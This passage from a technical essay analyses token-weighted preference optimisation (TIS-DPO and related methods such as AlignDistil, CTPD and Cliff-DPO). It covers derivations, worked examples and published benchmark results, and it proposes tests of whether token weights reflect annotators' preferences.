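| "Mary" | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.250 | 3.86 | 1.35 |
| "Percy" | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.750 | 0.05 | −3.05 |

The log-ratios are 4.39 apart, twice the reward gap. If the base model wrote "Mary" only 25% of the time, they would be 3.05 and −1.35, which are also 4.39 apart. So the base model doesn't affect the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, but it still shifts both of them through the constant. TIS-DPO uses the individual log-ratios rather than their difference, so the shift affects the weights.

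Supervised fine-tuning gave ideal ratios of 1.5 for "Mary" and 0.25 for "Percy" in the same situation, a sixfold difference. With DPO the difference is 81-fold, and it depends on $\beta$. At about $\beta = 2.5$ the two methods would produce the same contrast, and at the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues use, the log-ratios would be 44 apart. This supports their explanation that DPO produces more contrastive models, although in theory a developer can get almost any amount of contrast by changing $\beta$.

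The ideal solution also removes the difference between writers that distorted supervised fine-tuning, because DPO's loss depends on which of two given texts won, not on how often each writer produces such texts. A stock phrase that annotators ignore gets no reward, even if the writer who uses it wins 90% of the pairs. This no longer holds if the developer kept only the pairs that one writer won, because the writer's identity then predicts every label.

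### Credit for the rest of the response

The derivation so far concerns whole responses, and TIS-DPO needs a value for each token. One obtains it by adding up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with the same $t$ tokens. Define two forecasts of the final reward, each an average over the ways in which $\pi_0$ might finish the response:

$$V^+_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid x, y^{\le t}\right], \qquad V^-_t = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{-r/\beta} \mid x, y^{\le t}\right]$$

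The exponentials make $V^+$ lean towards the best possible endings and $V^-$ towards the worst. When $\beta$ is large, both approach the ordinary average. The log-ratio of token $t$ is then

$$s_t = \frac{(V^+_t - V^+_{t-1}) + (V^-_t - V^-_{t-1})}{\beta}$$

A token scores highly if it raises the expected reward of the whole response. The score is therefore an advantage, which compares the token with the average choice at that point, rather than an immediate reward, which would measure only the token's own contribution.

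The responses about hacked customer data show the difference. The winning one begins "It is unethical" and the losing one begins "One strategy". Suppose the base model starts with "It" or "One" equally often, and a refusal follows "It" 90% of the time and "One" 10% of the time. A refusal has a reward of 2, advice on using the data has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The table treats everything after the first word as a single token.

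| Response | Log-ratio of the first word | Log-ratio of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It", then a refusal | 1.42 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| "It", then advice | 1.42 | −3.42 | −2.00 |
| "One", then a refusal | −1.42 | 3.42 | 2.00 |
| "One", then advice | −1.42 | −0.58 | −2.00 |

The totals depend only on the reward. Within the winning response, however, "It" gets a weight of 4.12, more than twice the 1.79 given to the refusal it introduces, though the word itself is harmless and useless. The same refusal would get the maximum weight of 4.48 after "One", where it is unexpected.

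Liu and colleagues describe the log-ratio as an estimate of the token's reward, but their own loss calls for an advantage. They start from a token-level version of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t \in y_w} A_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. This works because the total reward of a response equals the value of the prompt plus the sum of the advantages, and both responses share the prompt. The mismatch lies in their definition of the ideal dataset, which concerns the expected reward of the next token.

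An advantage also depends on how well the base model would finish the response. If a correct approach to a problem is difficult and $\pi_0$ usually makes a mistake later, the opening of that approach can get a negative log-ratio, even in a response that completes it correctly. In practice, the weights also tend to rise towards the end of long responses, both winning and losing, for no reason that is obvious from the formula.

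### One trained model or two

A cheaper design skips the reversed run and compares the DPO model with its own reference. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, use this one-sided advantage to pass preferences from a large teacher model to a small student:

$$A_t = \beta\left(\log \pi^+(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})\right)$$

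Here $\pi^+$ is the teacher after DPO, $\pi_0$ is the teacher before it, and $y^t$ can be any next token. The student generates a response, and the two teachers assign an advantage to every token in the vocabulary at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards tokens with a high advantage, and a supervised fine-tuning term on reference answers preserves the student's general abilities. The training signal therefore covers tokens that the student didn't generate, whereas TIS-DPO only weights the tokens in the dataset.

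For whole responses, the ideal one-sided log-ratio is $r/\beta$ plus a constant, so it ranks them exactly as the two-sided one does. The two differ more for single tokens, because $\pi^+$ can't exceed 1 and so $\pi^+/\pi_0$ can't exceed $1/\pi_0$. In the *Frankenstein* example, the ratio for "Mary" is 1.29 and couldn't exceed 1.33 however strongly annotators preferred the right name. Similarly, if a base model already refused harmful requests 95% of the time, the refusal could hardly get a high weight. The two-sided ratio has no such limit, because $\pi^-$ can fall towards zero.

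In *AlignDistil*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 preference pairs, and measured how often each reward ranked the winning response above the losing one. As a baseline, they also trained an ordinary reward model, which outputs a score directly.

| Reward | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
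|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| One-sided: DPO against its reference | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Two-sided: DPO against reversed DPO | 74.7% | 71.3% |

The two-sided reward was better on both sets, but the margins were small. The paper gives the sample size as 1,000, but the unrounded percentages fit whole numbers of pairs if there were 1,024. In that case, the two-sided reward ranked 18 more test pairs correctly than the one-sided reward and one more than the separate reward model. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points.

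Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reversed model, which they say captures subtle features of poor responses. Combining two training runs might also help simply by averaging out some of their errors. Averaging two forward runs with different random seeds would distinguish these explanations.

In AlignDistil, the contrast between the two models defines a new teacher instead of a weight for the loss. At each position the teacher's distribution is

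$$\pi^*(y^t) \propto \pi^+(y^t)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y^t)}{\pi^-(y^t)}\right)^{\alpha_t}$$

With $\alpha_t = 1$, this is the formula cDPO uses to score tokens in mathematical solutions. AlignDistil instead increases $\alpha_t$ with the total variation distance between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities over the vocabulary. The distance is 0.71 in the *Frankenstein* table, but it would be near zero at "Shelley", where the models agree. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the position, not on which token appears there.

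Replacing the one-sided reward with the two-sided one raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.5% to 19.5%. The two-sided version as described also uses the DPO model as the reference instead of the initial model, so the change in reward may not account for the whole gain.

In another experiment, raising the constant $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 nearly doubled the average length of the trained model's responses, from 2,332 to 4,434. A larger $\alpha$ moves further in the direction from the reversed model to the forward one, so length is probably part of the difference between them. The win rate also rose, from 18.4% to 25.2%, even though the benchmark adjusts for length. The adaptive $\alpha_t$ achieved a win rate of 21.2% with an average length of 2,424.

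### Weights from a model with a different tokenizer

The model that supplies the weights need not be the one in training. A larger model might judge tokens better, but models from different developers often split text differently, so their tokens don't match one to one. Nguyen, Phi and colleagues (2026), in *CTPD*, solve this by matching characters. They first fine-tune a teacher and a student on instructions. They then train two further copies of the teacher, one with DPO and one with reversed DPO, and transfer the weights in three steps:

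1. Record the start and end of every token in the original text, for both tokenizers.
2. Group the tokens into aligned spans, in which the teacher's tokens and the student's tokens cover exactly the same characters.
3. Add up the teacher models' log-ratios within each span, apply the clamp and exponential, and give the result to the student's tokens in that span.

Suppose the teacher splits "unethical" into "un" and "ethical", and the student splits it into "uneth" and "ical". The only shared boundaries are the ends of the word, so the whole word forms one span. If the teacher's log-ratios are 0.2 and 0.9, they sum to 1.1, which gives the span a weight of 3.0. This weight multiplies the student's reward for the whole word. The clamp acts on the sum, so spans with many tokens reach its bounds more easily than single tokens.

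Nguyen and colleagues keep TIS-DPO's bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 but train the contrastive teachers more gently, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.3$. They also use the instruction-tuned teacher as the student's reference model. In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen 2.5 14B and the student was Llama 3.1 8B, both trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the student's average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics for different sources of token weights.

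| Source of the weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher after DPO and reversed DPO | 67.4 |
| Student after DPO and reversed DPO | 65.9 |
| Teacher's weights divided by span length | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned teacher as $\pi^+$, fine-tuned student as $\pi^-$ | 64.5 |
| Random numbers between −1 and 1 | 54.8 |

The random weights are a harsh control because about half are negative, which reverses the label's effect on those tokens. Comparing the teacher's weights with the student's is more useful, and the teacher's scored 1.5 points higher.

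However, token weights from a larger model may not help on their own. Ordinary TIS-DPO, which uses the student for both the weights and the reference, scored 66.2. Nguyen and colleagues' method scored 65.3 with the teacher's weights and the student as reference, and 65.9 with the student's weights and the teacher as reference. It beat ordinary TIS-DPO only when the teacher supplied both. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

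### Stopping short of the ideal and overshooting it

The ideal log-ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ is 20 times the reward, so with ideal models, TIS-DPO's clamp would give almost every token that affected the reward either the largest or the smallest weight. A token that raised the forecast reward by 0.075 would reach the upper bound, although that gain improves a response's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.9%, and one that lowered it by 0.025 would reach the lower bound.

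One epoch of training presumably stops well before this point, so the spread of the weights depends on how far the models have moved. That distance depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and $\beta$. The same bounds can therefore clip the weights of many more tokens in one experiment than in another.

A short calculation shows what the log-ratio measures early in training. At $\pi_0$ the gradients of the forward and reversed losses are exact opposites. If the two runs see the data in the same order, they initially move the model's parameters by about $+\delta$ and $-\delta$. For a given token,

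$$\log \pi^{\pm} \approx \log \pi_0 \pm \delta \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Subtracting gives $2\,\delta \cdot g$. A token gets a high log-ratio if the training that favours winning responses also makes that token more probable. To first order the one-sided comparison gives half of this, so the reversed model adds no information yet. Its contribution is to cancel the last term, which both models share.

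That cancellation matters because DPO often makes winning responses less probable too. On the Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues found that the implied rewards of both winning and losing responses fell during ordinary DPO training. Suppose a useful word has a probability of 0.20 under $\pi_0$, and both runs lower it, to 0.15 under $\pi^+$ and 0.05 under $\pi^-$. The one-sided ratio is then 0.75, which marks the word as bad, while the two-sided ratio is 3, which marks it as good. The reversed model corrects the error as long as the decline affects both runs similarly.

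Longer training doesn't lead steadily to the ideal solution. The derivation assumes that either response in a pair has some true probability of being preferred, but a dataset usually contains one label per pair. The same response then wins every time in the data, so the loss keeps falling as the gap in reward grows without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implied rewards typically overfit and grow towards infinity, and that the probability of preferred responses sometimes goes to zero. The clamp would keep the weights finite, but it couldn't recover the differences between tokens past the same bound.

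The paper's remedy is to fit an explicit reward model to the data first, then train the language model until its implied reward matches the reward model's scores, which gives each pair a finite target. One could build contrastive models by matching the implied reward of $\pi^+$ to the scores and that of $\pi^-$ to their negatives, which would also set the scale of the log-ratios.

### A reversed model that writes badly

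Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on UltraFeedback and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. The DPO model scored 6.6, and the model trained with the labels swapped scored 2.5. GPT-4 chose the swapped-label model's answers in 3.1% of comparisons.

They take this as a good sign, since a clear difference in quality between winning and losing responses should make the weights more accurate. But a score of 2.5 suggests that the model is worse than the losing responses, most of which are ordinary answers from other language models. This is expected in theory, because reversed DPO favours whatever has the lowest reward among all the responses $\pi_0$ could write, whereas supervised fine-tuning would imitate the losing responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is one point lower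 than another's, reversed DPO multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 22,000.

The constant in the cancellation formula then becomes a problem. Suppose a single token decides whether the response to the hacked-data question is a refusal, advice or gibberish. Suppose also that the base model produces gibberish 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal models are as follows.

| Response | Reward | $\pi_0$ | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio |
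|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0.495 | 0.881 | 0.002 | 5.99 |
| Advice | 0 | 0.495 | 0.119 | 0.016 | 1.99 |
| Gibberish | −8 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.981 | −14.01 |

The refusal still correctly scores 4 points above the advice. But both have high positive log-ratios, because $\pi^-$ writes gibberish almost all the time and gives any sensible text a low probability. In a losing response, the advice token therefore gets the minimum weight of 0.22, so the token that made the response harmful would have little effect on training. Without the gibberish, its log-ratio would be −2.00 and it would get the maximum weight of 1.65. At $\beta = 0.1$, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.8 produce the same table, so the gibberish need not be much worse than the advice.

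Zhang and colleagues' accuracy test could not have detected this, because it compares two responses to the same prompt and any constant they share cancels out. The one-sided ratio avoids the problem. For this advice it is $0.119/0.495 = 0.24$, which correctly marks the advice as bad. Adding the reversed model protects against DPO's general decline in probability but risks creating a contrast between competent and incompetent text.

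One result from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that contrasting two models gives poor token weights when the models differ mainly in size and developer and neither has learned from preferences. They used the larger fine-tuned model as $\pi^+$ and the smaller one as $\pi^-$. The student trained with these weights scored 64.5, the same as a student trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO with no token weights scored 65.6.

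A higher $\beta$ or a lower learning rate for the reversed run should keep $\pi^-$ closer to the base model. Nguyen and colleagues use settings that differ from TIS-DPO's in both respects, but report no separate score for their reversed teacher. Alternatively, subtracting the average log-ratio of the two responses in each pair before clamping would remove much of a shift that affects all sensible text.

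### Preferences or superficial cues

The ideal solution ignores a winning writer's stock phrases only because it captures the real reason for each preference. A model trained on limited data may not learn that reason. In the earlier example, writer $A$ uses a phrase in 30% of responses and writer $B$ in 3%, and $A$ wins 90% of the pairs for unrelated reasons. When just one of the two responses contains the phrase, that response wins about 85% of the time. The phrase therefore predicts the label well, and a model can raise the probability of a fixed phrase much more easily than it can learn why $A$'s answers are better.

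*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than explicit ones, especially to data unlike their training data, even when both use the same training data, loss and language model. An implicit reward model derives the reward from a language model's probabilities, as DPO does, while an explicit one adds a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. Through theory and experiments, the researchers trace the gap to implicit models relying more heavily on superficial token-level cues.

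The way each reward is computed makes this plausible. An implicit reward is a sum over the exact tokens of a response. If training raises the probability of "unethical", a response that says "wrong" instead gets a higher reward only if the probability of "wrong" also rises. An explicit reward model can give the two responses similar scores if it represents them similarly.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently underperformed an explicit one in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' results partly conflict with this, since the two-sided reward matched the separate reward model on test pairs. But those pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the gap that Razin and colleagues describe is largest on unfamiliar data.

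TIS-DPO scores the same pairs that its contrastive models trained on, so poor generalisation to new prompts does little direct harm. Reliance on token-level cues is more serious because the weights are assigned to tokens. A reward model can favour the right response for the wrong reason and still be accurate, but a token weight with the same fault strengthens the wrong words. Memorisation adds to the risk. In the AlignDistil experiment, both implicit rewards were over three points more accurate on training pairs than on test pairs, while the separate reward model was slightly less accurate on training pairs. Cross-fitting would remove the advantage on training pairs but not the reliance on cues, because the cues recur throughout the dataset.

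Explicit reward models can't easily replace the DPO models because they are trained to score finished responses. Estimating a token's contribution would require comparing the scores of the unfinished response before and after that token, and the usual training doesn't make those scores meaningful. DPO models, by contrast, provide a probability for every token.

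## Checking whether the weights track the preference

No dataset records the true token weights, so a developer can only test the estimates indirectly. Most of the tests need only the contrastive models and some preference pairs, so a developer can run them before the final training run. Liu and colleagues published examples of TIS-DPO's weights, a comparison with words that GPT-4 considered important, and an analysis of how the weights change with position. The other tests below are proposals. Some have published results for related methods, but none has any for TIS-DPO's weights.

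### Ranking unseen pairs

If the log-ratios reflect the preference, their sum over a response should usually be higher for the winner than for the loser. To test this, a developer sets aside about 1,000 pairs, trains the contrastive models on pairs with other prompts, and counts how often the winner has the higher sum in the pairs set aside. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points. The prompt-based models haven't trained on any pairs, so the developer can test them on the whole dataset.

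The sums should use the log-ratios from before the clamp, because the bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 are not symmetric around zero. Random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 average +0.17 after clamping. A response with 100 extra tokens would have a sum about 17 higher from noise alone.

The test also needs both models. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracks whether the model being trained with DPO gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. That ranking uses only the trained model's probabilities, and it can be wrong when the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly. Suppose $\pi^+$ gives the winner a log-probability of −95 and the loser −85, while $\pi^-$ gives them −105 and −78. $\pi^+$ alone ranks the loser first, but the log-ratio ranks the winner first, with 10 for the winner and −7 for the loser.

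In the AlignDistil experiment, the contrast between DPO and reversed DPO ranked 71.3% of test pairs correctly, while DLMA's opposite prompts did little better than chance on existing datasets. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, also covers rewards derived from a DPO model and its reference. The DPO model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for a separate reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70.0% for a newer one built on Qwen3 8B. A developer should therefore take the test pairs from the dataset the weights are meant for, since a model can do badly on other people's preferences and still have learned those of its own annotators.

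Accuracy ignores the size of each reward gap, but the weights depend on it. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared differences in DPO's implicit reward with differences in UltraFeedback's quality scores. The most accurate variant beat the nearest baseline by about 8 points, but it did so by ranking more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Another variant was less accurate, but its reward differences correlated better with the score differences. If a dataset includes scores as well as labels, both accuracy and correlation are worth measuring.

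A good ranking doesn't prove that the right tokens have the high weights. Moving a response's entire log-ratio onto its final full stop would change neither the sum nor the ranking accuracy. A poor ranking is stronger evidence that the weights are wrong, but it isn't conclusive, because small errors across 200 tokens can hide a correct signal at two or three of them.

Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely on superficial cues, so a harder version of the test would reword the unseen responses without changing their meaning. If accuracy then fell sharply, the log-ratios would probably depend more on particular words than on meaning.

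### Reading the highest and lowest weights

Liu and colleagues shaded the tokens of four response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF according to their DPO-based weights. The prompts concern hacked customer data, starting a pyramid scheme, hiding money in offshore accounts and getting into a neighbour's bank account. They report high weights on safety-related words in the winning responses and on words that promote dangerous content in the losing ones, along with some noise.

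Four pairs can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often it fails. In all four, one response refuses or warns and the other gives harmful advice, so even a crude contrast would probably pick out the language of refusal. The researchers could also see the weights when they judged them. A fairer test would use randomly chosen responses and a reader who doesn't know the weights. The developer could show this reader ten high-weight tokens and ten random ones in context, and ask which ten look important.

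To find other faults, a developer can average the log-ratios for each token that occurs at least 50 times in the whole dataset, then read the 50 tokens with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest. "Unethical" near the top would be reassuring. Bullet points, greetings or words from the system prompt would suggest that the weights reflect style or instructions. The developer can also count the tokens whose weights are at the bounds of the clamp. If nearly all tokens are at the bounds, the weights in each kind of response have only two values in practice.

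However, plausible words did not necessarily decide the preference, and an odd-looking weight can be correct, because the ideal log-ratio falls on the first token that predicts the outcome. That token could be the "It" that opens a refusal.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a query and a response and asked it which words "contribute to the overall harmlessness of the response". They then calculated the average weight of those words and their average percentile rank among all the tokens in the response.

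| Source of the weights | Average weight | Average rank percentile |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-based | 0.947 | 88.3% |
| SFT-based | 0.882 | 77.8% |
| Prompt-based | 0.515 | 69.1% |

Randomly chosen words would have an average rank of about 50%, so all three methods do better than chance. Their order also matches the final models' order by safety, and the researchers suggest that the close agreement helps explain why the DPO-based weights worked best. But with only three methods, a random order would match one time in six.

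GPT-4's choices are not ground truth, because it had no access to the annotators' reasons for their preferences. The question also covered only harmlessness, while some PKU-SafeRLHF labels reflect a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. The instructions included a worked example based on the winning response about hacked data, with "unethical", "use", "any", "better" and "addressed" as the answer. "Use" and "any" are odd choices, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from. If the researchers took them from their own weights, the example biased GPT-4's choices toward those of the method being tested.

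A more serious weakness is the lack of a simple baseline. GPT-4 presumably picks content words and ignores words such as "the" and "of". Suppose content words make up 40% of the tokens, and a method ranks all of them above the rest but in random order. GPT-4's words would have an average rank of 80%, higher than the SFT-based result, even though the method uses no information about harm. Ranking tokens by how improbable they are under the original model would be another useful baseline.

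The percentile also does not measure false alarms. The researchers note that GPT-4's lists tend to have high precision but lower recall, so they did not count high weights on other words as errors. In a 200-token response, the 20 highest weights could all fall on stock phrases, and GPT-4's ten words could still have an average percentile of 87% if they held ranks 21 to 30.

The average weights are hard to interpret. With the published settings, the smallest possible weight in a winning response is 0.61, so the prompt-based average of 0.515 can't come from winning responses alone. The average may include losing responses, whose weights can range from 0.22 to 1.65, or the researchers may have rescaled the weights for this test. The paper mentions neither possibility and doesn't give the number of responses. The percentiles are more trustworthy because a simple rescaling would not change them.

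### Weights that rise with position

A developer can also correlate the weights with features that should have little to do with the preference, such as position, the one feature with published results. Liu and colleagues averaged their DPO-based weights at each position and found that the averages rise with position in long responses, both winning and losing. They think this is probably because DPO learns from whole responses, which may produce stronger signals at later positions, where the model has more context.

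The weights rise through both winning and losing responses, so the log-ratios must generally increase through winning responses and decrease through losing ones. The contrast between the two kinds of response must therefore grow as the text goes on. If all log-ratios drifted upwards instead, the weights would fall in losing responses.

The rise in average weight at later tokens fits the researchers' explanation, but it also fits memorisation, because a model that has trained on a response can reproduce it more easily after 200 tokens of context than after five. Scoring unseen pairs would separate the two explanations, since memorisation can't cause a rise there. Averaging could also create the rise. Only long responses have a 400th token, so if long responses have higher weights throughout, the average rises even if the weights don't rise within any single response. Grouping responses by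 length before averaging would rule this out.

To counter the drift, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weight of token $N$ by $\lambda^{N-1}$, with $\lambda = 0.995$. The factor is 0.61 at token 100, 0.37 at token 200 and 0.14 at token 400. The share of responses that Llama-Guard judged safe rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, so unsafe responses fell by about a third. The win rate against DPO rose from 79.3% to 79.9%. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of the improvement may be chance.

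The improvement doesn't show that the decay corrected the drift. The decay factor depends only on a token's position, so it doesn't adjust to how much the weights rise in each response. The decay also limits the influence of long responses. If every weight starts at 1, the decayed weights of a 1,000-token response add up to 199, only 2.5 times the total for a 100-token response. And the decay concentrates training on the opening, where many answers to harmful requests become either a refusal or advice. In an essay or a mathematical solution, it would reduce the weight of the decisive passage if that passage came late. Dividing each weight by the average at its position, among responses of similar length, would target the drift more directly.

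### Length, rare words and the source of the text

Weights that mainly reflect length can pass the ranking test. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the pairs. If the log-ratios rank 90% of those pairs correctly but only 30% of the pairs where the shorter response won, their overall accuracy is 69%, even though they do worse than guessing on the second group. A developer should report the two groups separately or test on pairs of similar length. DPO-based weights carry this risk, because length seemed to be part of the contrast between the forward and reversed models in AlignDistil.

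Noise can inflate the weights of rare words. If a token's true log-ratio is zero but its estimate has errors with a standard deviation of 1, its weight after the clamp averages 1.52 in winning responses and 1.02 in losing ones, because the clamp cuts off the large weights in losing responses. Training would then reinforce rare words in winning responses about 50% more than a well-estimated neutral word. To detect this, a developer can group tokens by frequency and compare each group's average log-ratio with its average weight. A log-ratio near zero with a weight well above 1 suggests noise. The developer could also measure the noise directly by training a second $\pi^+$ on the same data with a different random seed, since the log-ratio between the two versions should be zero everywhere.

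If the dataset records who or what wrote each response, a developer can compare writers across responses with the same outcome. If writer $A$'s losing responses have consistently higher sums than writer $B$'s, the contrast may reflect who wrote the response. Repeating the ranking test on pairs where both responses have the same writer shows how much accuracy remains without that clue.

Such correlations don't prove a fault by themselves, because annotators may have preferred longer answers and one writer may be better than another. The labels provide a baseline. If the longer response wins 55% of the pairs but has the higher sum of log-ratios in 85% of them, the weights depend on length much more than the annotators' choices did.

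### Changing the prompts or shuffling the labels

Prompt-based weights should stay similar when the prompts are reworded. A developer can write several pairs of prompts with the same meaning, score the same responses under each pair, and correlate the log-ratios token by token. A low correlation means the weights depend on phrasing. For a baseline, the developer can use an irrelevant pair of prompts, one describing the assistant as an early riser and the other as a late riser. If the log-ratios from this pair are nearly as large as those from the real prompts, much of the apparent contrast comes from using two different system prompts, whatever their content.

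For the trained routes, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels. The developer tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its winner and loser, then trains two new contrastive models. Accuracy on unseen pairs should fall to about 50%. On the training pairs, the new weights show what noise and memorisation can produce without any real preference. If they also rise with position, or favour the same rare words as the original weights, those patterns don't depend on the preference.

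In the closest published experiment, Liu and colleagues swapped the labels of a random 20% of pairs. They measured the safety of the final models, not the weights.

| Training | Safe responses, original labels | Safe responses, 20% exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| SFT-based weights | 89.6% | 84.7% |
| DPO-based weights | 96.7% | 93.2% |

The smaller losses with weights are indirect evidence that the contrastive models did more than memorise. If they had only memorised, a mislabelled pair would get the same large weights as a correct one. If they learned the general pattern, a harmful response mislabelled as the winner gets low weights, and so does the safe response mislabelled as the loser. At the bounds of the clamp, tokens in a mislabelled pair would count less than a seventh as much as those in a correct pair. However, part of the difference may be because the weighted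 models started so close to 100%.

### Counting correct continuations

Mathematics allows a much stronger test. A developer could generate continuations, as Lin and colleagues did to find critical tokens, and measure how much each token changes the chance of a correct answer. The developer could then compare that change, in log-odds, with the token's log-ratio.

Ko and colleagues used continuations to find *cliff tokens*, at which the chance of success drops sharply. They had the model write 64 continuations from every position. With $\hat p_t$ as the share of correct answers after token $t$, the token is a cliff if

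$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1 - \hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1 - \hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. The drop must be at least 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the starting chance of success. A drop from 60% to 40% would not qualify, but a token in one solution by Qwen3-4B did because it cut the chance of success from 69% to 34%. The ideal contrastive log-ratio for that drop is about −1.5.

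The researchers tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 problems, which gave 1,610 solutions. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of these solutions. About a third of the 358 still reached the right answer, including the Qwen3-4B solution, in which the model later wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

To check that the tokens mattered, Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. On GSM1K, a newer set of problems similar to GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 60% of attempts from before the token and 23% from after it. On MATH500 the figures were 54% and 27%. These averages cover only 21 solutions on GSM1K and 27 on MATH500.

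Given 64 attempts, the models solved each of these problems at least once without the token. That was almost guaranteed, because a cliff requires at least about an 18% chance of success beforehand, which makes 64 failures in a row extremely unlikely.

Some cliffs were probably chance fluctuations. If the true chance of success stays at 50%, about one in 300 positions still meets the rule for a cliff, and a long solution has many positions. The new continuations support this. For Qwen3-4B, removing the token raised success only from 36% to 38% on incorrect GSM1K solutions and from 61% to 62% on correct MATH500 solutions, although each token had originally shown a drop of at least 18 points. Averages over four and nine solutions are rough, but real drops of that size should have been visible.

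Continuations also show that someone who reads the weights expecting the largest at the visible mistake would reject many correct ones. Lin and colleagues compared their critical tokens, after which no continuation succeeded, with the errors that people had marked in 100 incorrect solutions from each of two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The critical token differed from the marked error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. In the MATH solutions, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times.

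Contrastive models may be unable to detect some cliffs. Qwen3-8B gave 48% of its cliff tokens a probability near 1, compared with 9% for Llama-3.2-1B. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ both inherit that probability for a token, the log-ratio is near zero and the token gets an ordinary weight. Ko and colleagues trained three models specifically against such tokens, and the tokens' average probability changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Contrastive models are trained for longer, which might have more effect.

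### What the cDPO reproduction shows

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Ko and colleagues report how often cDPO's contrastive scores agree with the tokens found using continuations. But Ko and colleagues did compare models trained with cDPO to models trained with their own method, Cliff-DPO, which applies the DPO loss only at cliff positions, with the cliff token as the loser and a safer alternative as the winner. The table gives average accuracy over Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The Cliff-DPO row leaves out tokens that the model chose with near certainty.

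| Training | GSM8K | GSM1K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 57.1% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 62.3% | 56.9% | 42.6% |
| cDPO | 65.4% | 61.5% | 43.1% |
| Cliff-DPO | 65.2% | 60.7% | 45.0% |

cDPO clearly beat DPO on the first two benchmarks, but only slightly on the third, where it did worse than DPO with Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison isn't clean. The DPO models trained for only one epoch, on fewer pairs and at a fortieth of cDPO's learning rate. cDPO also reduces the penalty on predictable text, which could help even if its scores missed every critical token.

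Cliff-DPO reached similar accuracy with far fewer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, its loss covered about 34,000 token positions, compared with 3.2 million for cDPO. A small set of well-chosen tokens can evidently provide most of the training signal, but this doesn't establish that cDPO's weights fall on the same tokens.

A direct comparison would now take fairly little compute, because Ko and colleagues released their continuation results for all seven models. A developer could train contrastive models from one of the seven, score the released solutions, and count how many cliff tokens are among the lowest log-ratios. Producing the continuations took the most compute, at 4,047 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 2.5 per solution. Sampling less densely reduces the compute but is less accurate. When the researchers compared success only at every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliffs.

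Contrastive models are an attractive substitute because they need far less compute than generating continuations. Lin and colleagues put their compute at 0.002% of that needed for continuations on GSM8K, but they count a pass over a whole solution as equal to generating a single token. Counting tokens on both sides, with solutions of about 135 tokens, gives roughly 0.3%.

### Why open-ended preferences lack such a measure

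A model can just as easily finish a half-written answer about customer data 64 times, but no program can decide which endings people would prefer, so annotators would have to judge each one. Judging 64 endings at each token of a 200-token response would take 12,800 comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues found that choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds, and at that rate a single response would take about 1,500 hours. Annotators also disagree with one another, whereas a mathematical problem has a fixed answer.

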